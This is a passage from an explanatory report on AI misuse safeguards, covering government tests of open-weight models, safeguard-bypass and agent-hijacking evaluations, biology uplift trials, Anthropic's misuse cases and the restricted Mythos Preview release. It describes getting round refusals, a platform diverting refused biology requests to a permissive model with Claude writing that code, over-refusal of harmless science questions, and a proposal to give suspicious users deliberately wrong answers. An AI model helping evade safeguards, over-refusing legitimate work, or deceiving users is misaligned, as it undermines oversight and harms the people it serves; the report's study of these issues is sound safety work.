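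Some developers set conditions in their licences. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists acceptable-use rules for several models and a clause in GLM-5.3's licence that requires a security review above a $10 billion threshold. Courts haven't tested many of these terms, and criminals can ignore them.

### What government and independent tests found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 soon after its release in June 2026 and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious cyber questions, even when testers added the most effective of 30 published methods for getting round refusals. But it never refused any of the ten tasks in which it worked as an agent to turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

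The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* covers a separate test by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both harmless and harmful uses. This is compatible with CAISI's milder-sounding result if SaferAI's tasks didn't state a harmful purpose. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested and less often than other Chinese ones.

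CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it tested only what they could get by asking. It did not test versions with the refusals removed, which a bad actor can run privately.

The model did better at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document to take control of someone else's agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on it, though it withstood attacks tailored to each model for fewer rounds than American closed models did. This resistance protects honest users but does not stop malicious ones. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models performed worst in a December comparison of how safely models behave as agents.

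The American and British institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. Moonshot had released it as a hosted service on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used two main tests:

- **ExploitBench** contains 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable version and has to build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, while the best models managed it on 20 of the flaws on average.
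- **The Last Ones** is a simulated company network with about 20 computers and a 32-step route through it, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average and GLM-5.2 completed 11, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 finished the whole attack.

Kimi K3 attempted all of this work despite its safeguards. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone gives it a way in. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so succeeding against a real company would be harder. The American models ran without some of their usual safeguards, so the gap in ability between them and Kimi K3 is larger than the gap an ordinary criminal would notice.

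Moonshot published the weights. The institutes' preliminary results came out on July 23, four days before the planned date, but there is no public sign that they affected the decision.

### How many months open models trail closed ones

Estimates of the lag depend on what the tests measure:

| Measure | Lag |
|---|---|
| AISI, short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
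| CAISI, all abilities, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, all abilities, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | About 4 months on average |
| Hugging Face, general ranking | 2 to 5 months |

Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026) reports the DeepSeek figure, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports the one from Epoch AI, a research institute. For cyberattacks, AISI's overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is probably the most useful. It is based on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task, and on a smaller number of simulated networks. The lag has narrowed since 2025, when it was six to ten months for most of the year.

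Mozilla calculates a lag of 4.4 months from the length of task that models can complete. That length doubles about every 5.5 months for closed models, so at any moment the best closed model can handle tasks about

2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74 times as long.

Mozilla's doubling time for open models is shorter, at 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But it's easier to follow a leader than to overtake one, so the gap may not close on that schedule.

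In the formal model, the safeguard that matters for a task is the weakest one among the models that can do it. Once an open-weight model can do the task, anyone able to run and alter that model faces almost no safeguard from then on. A closed model's safeguards can therefore keep a particular hacking ability away from determined attackers for perhaps four to seven months. A developer that spends the first three months building a classifier has used up much of that time.

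Anthropic's real-time blocking of prohibited cyber activity took longer than that, arriving up to a year after the extortion campaign of June 2025. If the lag AISI measured in 2025 held, open-weight models as good at hacking as the Claude models of mid-2025 had probably arrived by about April 2026. The blocking was still worthwhile because it protected newer and stronger models and many bad actors will keep using whatever is convenient.

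AISI sees the lag as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. It also warns that its figures can't be used to predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. Kimi K3 appeared three months later and was still well behind them.

Price may matter as much as ability to a criminal who can make many attempts. A full attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to AISI. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude, although it didn't get as far into the network.

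### What is known about criminal and state use

Much less is publicly known about the misuse of open-weight models than about the misuse of closed ones, because developers don't see what people ask a model running on a private computer.

Much of the evidence consists of closed developers' partial accounts of the phishing groups that looked into using DeepSeek, the Chinese law enforcement campaigns with self-hosted models, the users who left Claude for open-source models, and Mali's locally run surveillance platform. These accounts show that some bad actors want models they can run themselves, but contain little evidence of what they achieve with them. Criminals' claims to have independent models aren't reliable either, as the Xanthorox case showed. A small number of known cases could mean that misuse is rare, perhaps because the best closed models are still more useful, or that nobody is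 in a position to notice it.

### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models let people use AI without sending their data to the developer. A hospital can keep patient records on its own computers, and a security team can examine a break-in without giving an outside company a map of its network. The Kimi customers whose confidential code and surveillance footage ended up with Anthropic could have avoided this by running the model themselves. AISI adds that a developer can't alter or discontinue a model that users already have, and that some safety research, including AISI's own, requires access to weights.

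Independence from a few large companies matters most to people those companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla, which campaigns for open technology, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for the Māori language. It also describes farmers in East Africa who identify diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs offline on a phone. Lambert, who builds open models, asks why anyone should trust a single group to govern such a powerful technology.

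Supporters argue that openness helps defence too, since more people can find and fix flaws. Zhang doubts that this is enough. An attacker needs to find only one weakness while a defender has to cover them all, and defenders can't fully trust unreliable AI tools in their most important systems. Early polling of experts suggests that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term.

Much of the debate turns on marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds to what people could already do:

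marginal risk = expected harm with the new model − expected harm with existing tools.

Under this test, critics can't blame a model for information anyone could find with a search engine. The test also favours releases that only match what is already available. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how well they would resist tampering. According to Zhang, the larger one scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology questions, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities, though the similar scores suggest the addition was small.

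The result depends heavily on which existing tools the comparison includes. A developer's release will look safer next to a closed model with its safeguards switched off than next to the same model when it refuses dangerous requests.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each new open-weight model raised the expected harm by 10%, every release might look acceptable by itself, but ten of them would multiply the harm by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one developer's decision, but it doesn't show whether all developers' decisions together are safe.

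### Does competition lead developers to publish?

Publishing a model's weights is a good way for a company that is behind to win users. In a general ranking from September 2026 that Mozilla cites, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. This fits the prediction that companies that are behind will launch with weaker safeguards, although companies publish weights for many reasons. Some developers believe in openness, while chipmakers want to promote their products. 华尔街见闻 reports that Nvidia and AMD released more new models on Hugging Face in 2026 than any other company, many of them tuned to show off their own chips.

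The same article says that China's lead in open models is pushing large American companies back into releasing them. Meta, for example, has published a version of its Muse Spark model. Open models also put pressure on the prices of closed ones. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that nobody will pay much for a closed model if a free one is nearly as good.

Competition is therefore a likely cause of many open releases. It's harder to show that competition made any particular release less safe, because no published document records a developer releasing weights early or skipping a test to beat a rival. Zhang argues that competition between companies and countries discourages any one developer from holding back. Governments have recognised that restricting open release is one of the strongest safeguards available, but they have no clear process for deciding when to do it. According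 to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

### Checks before release

Because developers can't recall released weights, they have to test for what people will do with them later. Zhang proposes that developers first specify the attacker they have in mind, using six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A test designed around a novice with a free weekend could miss what a funded team could do by retraining the model for six months.

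Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) make broader recommendations in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and many research institutes. Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, they want developers to test for dangerous abilities before deployment, set limits in advance and keep the option of shutting a system down. Developers lose that last option when they release a model's weights. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had fairly stable arrangements in an area that included governing open-source AI.

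DeepSeek adopted the most detailed checks of this kind on December 3, 2026. Its new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews, it places each model in one of three tiers for each danger:

| Tier | The model's ability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
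|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed ones | Analysis of unacceptable risks, measures to reduce them, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Equal to or above leading closed models | As for L2, plus a documented safety margin |

DeepSeek will also test every model without its external filters, as a malicious user would run it, before publishing the weights. Approval to offer a model as a hosted service no longer means approval to publish its weights. The teams that test models must be independent of those that release them, although the ethics committee draws its members from management, product and operations as well as safety.

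DeepSeek's risk management policy relies on expert judgement rather than fixed numerical limits, and the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis for the most capable models. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), 刘 doubts that companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with profit. For a model that reaches L3, however, safety and profit might both be reasons to withhold the weights, since DeepSeek could earn more by keeping the model as a paid service.

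The tiers also make DeepSeek's caution depend on its rivals. Suppose DeepSeek has a model slightly better at hacking than any published one, which puts the model in L2. If Z.ai then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval, although it is as dangerous as before. This is reasonable in terms of marginal risk, because attackers would already have something better. But if other developers adopted the same rule, each release would loosen the requirements for the next.

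## Biology: safeguards added before proof of danger

In the earlier cases, developers built most of the safeguards after someone had abused a model. Biology is the main exception. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each launched a model with stricter biological safeguards, though both admitted they couldn't show that their model was dangerous. As far as Anthropic knows, it was the first company to publicly share evidence of possible misuse for biological weapons, in a report of September 2026.

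### Two thresholds, and doubt about both models

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with stricter protections than it had used for any earlier model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* explains that ASL-3 is partly meant for models that could "substantially increase" someone's ability to obtain or make weapons of mass destruction. The main worry is people with basic technical training, since experts need less help.

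Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But the company explained at the launch that its policy also required the stricter protections if it couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 had clearly outscored the previous model in the relevant tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out the danger.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI's "High" threshold is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. However, its earlier models had already been close to the threshold, and a series of small improvements could cross it without any single one looking important. OpenAI treated GPT-5 the same way in August.

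OpenAI's test results were mixed. ChatGPT agent scored above the 80th percentile of PhD-level experts on multiple-choice questions about laboratory know-how, but did worse than the median expert at finding and fixing errors in laboratory procedures. Seven specialists who tried a version without refusals thought it could cut days of research to minutes, particularly for graduate students with laboratory experience. They also found that it made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. The people who stood to gain most were therefore more skilled than the novices in OpenAI's threshold.

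Waiting for better evidence would have taken a long time. The first large laboratory trial of uplift began in June 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, nine months after the launch of Opus 4. Anthropic also wanted to test and refine its protections before it needed them. The argument for acting early is good in biology, where a single failure could be catastrophic and a later fix wouldn't undo it. It is weaker for fraud, where developers can learn from early cases with less harm.

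### What the safeguards consist of

Anthropic's main protection is a set of classifiers that block a narrow range of dangerous material in real time. They are meant to stop a user from getting help through the many stages of making a weapon, rather than to block every isolated fact anyone could look up. The company also pays outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and uses more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft.

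Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that these measures meet the company's own standard. The public version leaves out sensitive details, so outsiders can't check the whole argument.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and added systems that flag suspicious requests for expert review, according to Fortune (2025).

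### Which developers followed

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices. One of them was Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro reached an early-warning level for these dangers but stayed below the company's critical threshold. Google added protections as a precaution.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) measured how widely developers had adopted such precautions. The researchers, mostly from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 52 models from ten developers on 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for ordinary users. They retested four leading models on July 2, a few weeks later.

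| Model | Refused in first test | Refused in July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model | 47.1% | Not retested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | 33.4% | Not retested |
| Mistral's three models | 9% to 10% | Not retested |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | Not retested |

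Meta's Llama 3.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 also refused less than 30% of the questions. The Llama model dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence of what Meta does now. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy covers biological dangers, but the company adopted it about a year and a half after Anthropic and OpenAI acted.

Google's improvement is the most instructive because the company could probably have made it at launch. None of Gemini's refusals in the first test came from a filter outside the model, but almost all of them did in July, and its answers to harmless questions hardly changed. Nothing public explains the declines at OpenAI and xAI, so they aren't evidence that either company loosened its safeguards to attract customers.

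Even the four models that refused most often answered many questions on one topic, which Marshall and colleagues don't name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it. The test counts any answer as a failure, even an incorrect one, so it measures how often models answer rather than how much uplift they provide.

### What happens when novices use models

Companies started worrying partly because models did so well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But such tests don't measure how well a model can help a beginner carry out an experiment.

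*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do biology work in a real laboratory. For eight weeks, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resembled the production of a virus, using a harmless virus. Participants were randomly assigned either to a group that could use the leading models of the day, with their safety classifiers switched off, or to a group that had only the internet.

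Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, which 69% of people with models did successfully, compared with 55% of people without. That difference just missed statistical significance. People with models also got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

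That range is too wide to show that the models were harmless. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and skilled forecasters had expected completion rates of 27% with models and 12% without, so they overestimated both the beginners and the models. Both groups of participants found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching somebody do them.

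Rodriguez et al. (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, read the conversations from the 2025 trial and found that the models often gave participants wrong advice. They report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice on the same work, so if wrong advice was much of the reason the models didn't help, the trial's result is already out of date. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, also argue against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills.

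Models helped much more with work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that people with models were 4.16 times more accurate. This figure is a ratio of odds, so it overstates the change in accuracy. If 5% of answers are correct without a model, the odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which is an accuracy of

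0.219 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 18%.

That agrees with the roughly 17% in the paper, so accuracy rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect. Novices with models also beat experts without them on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The advantage disappeared on a long virology task for which both groups received the key research paper, perhaps because the models had mainly been helping people find information. Mistakes in running that task make the result less reliable.

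Zhang and colleagues also say that 89.6% of the people with models gave no sign of having trouble with the safeguards. But some of them may have had trouble without showing it, and only 11% of participants used Opus 4, so the finding shows little about Anthropic's stricter protections.

Amazon ran the largest trial of attack planning. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. In the biological part, which had 139 participants, a pre-release model gave no material uplift. To count as material, an improvement had to be statistically significant, cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appear both when people started from scratch and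 when they revised an existing plan, so a smaller benefit could have gone uncounted. The model did give material uplift in the radiological part, and Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test before a wider release.

Reflection, a developer of open-weight models, compared a pre-launch version of its Beam model with Moonshot's Kimi K3 to help judge how much risk Beam's release would add. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the trial as small, with no laboratory work and no statistically significant result, so the trial can't settle that question.

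None of these trials shows that a model from 2025 could help a complete beginner make a weapon from start to finish, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have acted before their models crossed either threshold. That doesn't make the decision a mistake, because the laboratory trial couldn't rule out a moderate effect and the models have improved since. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites work showing that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus. It also suggests that people with some university training may gain more than beginners, because they ask better questions and notice more errors. Manual skill may also become less of an obstacle. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote and ran a working DNA assembly procedure on a laboratory robot.

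The connection between uplift and actual harm is even less certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. They had very little data on such outbreaks to base this judgement on.

### Five research projects on Claude

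The people in Anthropic's five biological cases were working scientists. Anthropic does not assert that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries. Withholding these details is fair to the scientists, but nobody outside the company can then check how worrying the research was.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Such research can help with vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application suggested that civilians were running the project but placed the work at a military institute. This increased Anthropic's concern, although armed forces also do defensive medical research.

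The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform's developers got some of their access to Claude through resellers. They saw Claude's refusals as a problem for their customers, so they built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

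Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and told the other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days. The developers then made the diversion more systematic, and before releasing a new version they checked that prohibited biology requests went to a more permissive model instead of Claude. Claude wrote much of the code for this because the developers described it as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The chikungunya project had also continued, and Claude helped edit its documents, which now described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function.

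In the second case, a researcher outside the United States spent several weeks using Claude to plan work on how a dangerous bird flu virus adapts to mammals. The researcher hid their location but seemed to belong to a credible institution. The project was at an early stage, though the data suggested the group probably had physical samples. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this subject on its stronger models, so the entire exchange, which ran to thousands of messages, took place on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5.

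Anthropic estimates that the uplift was limited and the help mostly clerical. This seems a little understated, because Anthropic also describes Claude helping to design studies and decide which experiments to prioritise. But these were weak models, and the company says neither could do expert-level biological research.

The other three projects met little resistance. In one, a customer of a reseller had Opus 5 write a complete grant application, in about an hour, on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The classifiers let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. In the other two, researchers in state-supported programmes worked on venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals. One researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports. Anthropic designed its classifiers to keep known, potentially catastrophic weapons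 from novices, so they were not meant to stop this work.

The cases show that scientists in state programmes want American models enough to get round Anthropic's regional checks. Anthropic says the cases are not evidence that Claude is contributing to an imminent biological threat.

### Did the safeguards work?

Anthropic believes its classifiers protected the areas they were designed to protect. The influenza case is the best evidence for this. The researcher clearly wanted Claude's help and had weeks to look for it, but never got it from a strong model. The results in *BioTIER* are consistent with this. Opus 4.8 refused about 95% of the high-risk questions, compared with 41% for Haiku 4.5 and 28% for Sonnet 4. The safeguards reduced the quality of the help the researcher got but didn't stop the project.

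The safeguards did less well in the chikungunya case. The classifier blocked the original grant request, but Claude later helped edit documents from the same project and wrote code that sent other dangerous requests elsewhere. Neither task required a dangerous biological answer, so a classifier looking for such answers could easily miss both.

Whether the diversion made the public safer depends on how much weaker the other model was than Claude at biology. If the two were about equal, the scientists lost almost nothing when the platform switched. Anthropic doesn't name the model or report its answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

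*BioTIER* suggests that it is easy to find a model that will answer biology questions it should refuse. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone usually answered 95% of these questions, and using six models raised this only to 97.5%. But many of the most permissive models are old or weak, and their answers may be wrong.

Both cases support the prediction that abuse moves to the least guarded model that is capable enough, although it isn't clear that this research was abuse. The platform moved requests between companies, while the influenza researcher used Anthropic's weaker models. The researcher might also have used other companies' models, which Anthropic couldn't see. Anthropic could have limited such use of its own smaller models by putting its stricter classifiers on them too. It presumably judged those models too weak to need the classifiers, which is reasonable for novices seeking a weapon but less obviously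 so for a trained virologist.

The precautions of 2025 fit the formal model less well. Nobody had sued Anthropic or OpenAI over biological misuse, and no regulator had forced them to act, yet both took on extra costs and annoyed some customers. One explanation is that a pandemic, unlike a romance scam, would also harm the developer, as in the original race model. Another is that both companies had published thresholds in advance and would have looked bad ignoring them. No public document shows that either company delayed or weakened these safeguards because of a rival.

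### The cost to honest scientists

Strict safeguards also block legitimate work. Marshall and colleagues asked the models 144 harmless questions, some of them deliberately close to dangerous subjects. Most models answered more than 98%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76% and Opus 4.7 answered 79%. The questions they failed to answer were concentrated among those closest to dangerous subjects. Such refusals would rarely affect most biologists but would often affect someone who studies dangerous viruses in order to stop them. The problem has probably grown since then, because Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model with restrictions on a wide range of biological research that could be used for good or harm.

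Gemini's record suggests that better-targeted filters can reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues raise the more troubling alternative of giving plausible but wrong answers to users who seem suspicious, because users who are refused know to look elsewhere. An honest scientist who received such an answer could waste months or have an accident.

The main proposal for reducing the conflict is verified access, in which a developer checks who scientists are and then lets them use abilities that it withholds from everyone else. Marshall and colleagues divide biological questions into three groups:

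- **Narrow topics that could lead to a catastrophe.** Models should refuse these for almost everyone, with rare exceptions for carefully vetted biosecurity specialists.
- **Research with clear medical value and notable potential for misuse.** Verified scientists should get answers.
- **Ordinary and closely related biology.** Everyone should get answers.

Anthropic reaches a similar conclusion from its toxin cases, in which the same request could lead to a painkiller or a poison. It wants to know who users are and where they work, and to keep enough of their data to investigate misuse.

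Verification also has weaknesses. A simple employment check might have let the influenza researcher through, because they appeared to belong to a credible institution. Institutions can also mislead their own staff. Anthropic points out that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme employed thousands of scientists who mostly believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A developer would therefore have to judge the institution and its government as well as the person, and many honest scientists would lose access because of where they work. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

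Keeping users' data also sacrifices some confidentiality. A drug company may have good commercial reasons to want its conversations deleted at once, but the chikungunya platform used a service that kept no data so that it could hide its requests.

Verified access still seems better than refusing every virologist or answering everyone, if scientists can appeal and universities outside the richest countries can realistically qualify. But it can't stop a researcher from using another company's model. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic blocked the work in the report's cases even though no law required it to. A developer that asks biologists for proof of identity may lose some of them to one that doesn't. Marshall and colleagues hope that developers will adopt their test as a common minimum, which would remove much of that disadvantage, but the developers with the lowest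 scores have the least reason to agree.

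## Claude Mythos Preview: a model held back from the public

The biology safeguards limited what public models would answer, but in April 2026 Anthropic withheld a whole model from the public. Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, but Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, in a programme called Project Glasswing, because it was so good at finding software flaws and building attacks on them. Anthropic restricted the model without waiting for anyone to abuse it, so the time to restriction doesn't apply. The useful measures are how long defenders had before similar models reached everyone else, and how many flaws they fixed in that time.

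### What the model could do

Researchers asked Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits when they repeated the experiment, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web programs, and Mozilla had since fixed them. In another test, both models tried to crash open-source programs from about 7,000 starting points. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten programs and Opus 4.6 of none.

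The model also found flaws that people and automated tools had missed for years. A 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues think attackers would have found the FFmpeg flaw hard to use, so it is better evidence of the model's skill than of the danger.

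The most worrying result for misuse came from Anthropic engineers with no formal security training. They asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. This suggests that the model greatly helps people who aren't security experts, although engineers at an AI company aren't typical amateurs.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust in April, because over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and Anthropic couldn't safely describe them. Instead, it published hashes, which are short codes calculated from documents. Once a document is released, anyone can use its hash to check that it hasn't changed. A match shows that Anthropic had written the document by April, but not that the flaw it describes was serious.

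Better evidence came within weeks, when Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the simulated network attacks that the UK's AISI uses as tests. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

### Who got access, and why

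Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners: the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, the non-profit Linux Foundation, and seven large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom). One of them, Google, competes directly with Anthropic. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to the model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

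Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models and that some might release them without adequate safeguards. Carlini and colleagues hadn't trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. Its skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which every frontier developer is pursuing. Defenders therefore needed to find and fix the worst flaws first. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say their main concern, ahead of the model's ability to find flaws, was its ability to turn them into the parts of an attack and join those parts into a complete one.

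On June 2 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals, as Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The combined programme has three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the one that suits their work.

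### How long the head start lasted

OpenAI announced its own model for defenders a week after Anthropic did. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses less security work than the ordinary GPT-5.4, and OpenAI first offered it to vetted companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI also opened its wider verification programme, which had started in February, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The programme predates Glasswing, so OpenAI may have planned much of this before it knew about Mythos Preview.

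OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether current safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) says that existing safeguards reduced the risk enough for a broad release of current models, and that versions of those safeguards should be enough for more powerful models. In May, after OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public, Anthropic said that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview.

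| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after April 7 |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview for selected defenders | 0 |
| April 14 | OpenAI offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders | 7 |
| About April 23 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 |
| May 7 | OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber | 30 |
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public, with security tasks blocked | 63 |
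| June 26 | OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners | 80 |
| July 16 | Moonshot releases Kimi K3 as a hosted service | 100 |

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) places the release of GPT-5.5 two weeks before May 7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are the two models that AISI singled out for their advances in hacking. If they are similar enough to compare, the public had a model of this kind 16 days after Mythos Preview was announced. The partners' head start was somewhat longer, because many of them had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement.

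Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) identifies that model as Fable 5. But Fable 5 gave attackers little of the ability that had caused the alarm, because it passed security and biology questions to the older Opus 4.8, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains. Attackers who wanted a model with no effective safeguards had to wait much longer. Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot published, was still well behind the best closed models in July.

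So the head start lasted a few weeks against attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards, and more than three months against those who couldn't. A few weeks is little time to repair software. In May Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, and 455 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

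Anthropic's own release came sooner than its statements suggested. On June 2 it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had the safeguards needed to make Mythos-level abilities generally available. It released Fable 5 a week later. Anthropic had described the difficulty as building safeguards that were both strong and precise. It may have solved the problem by giving up on precision, since blocking security work broadly is much easier than separating attackers from defenders.

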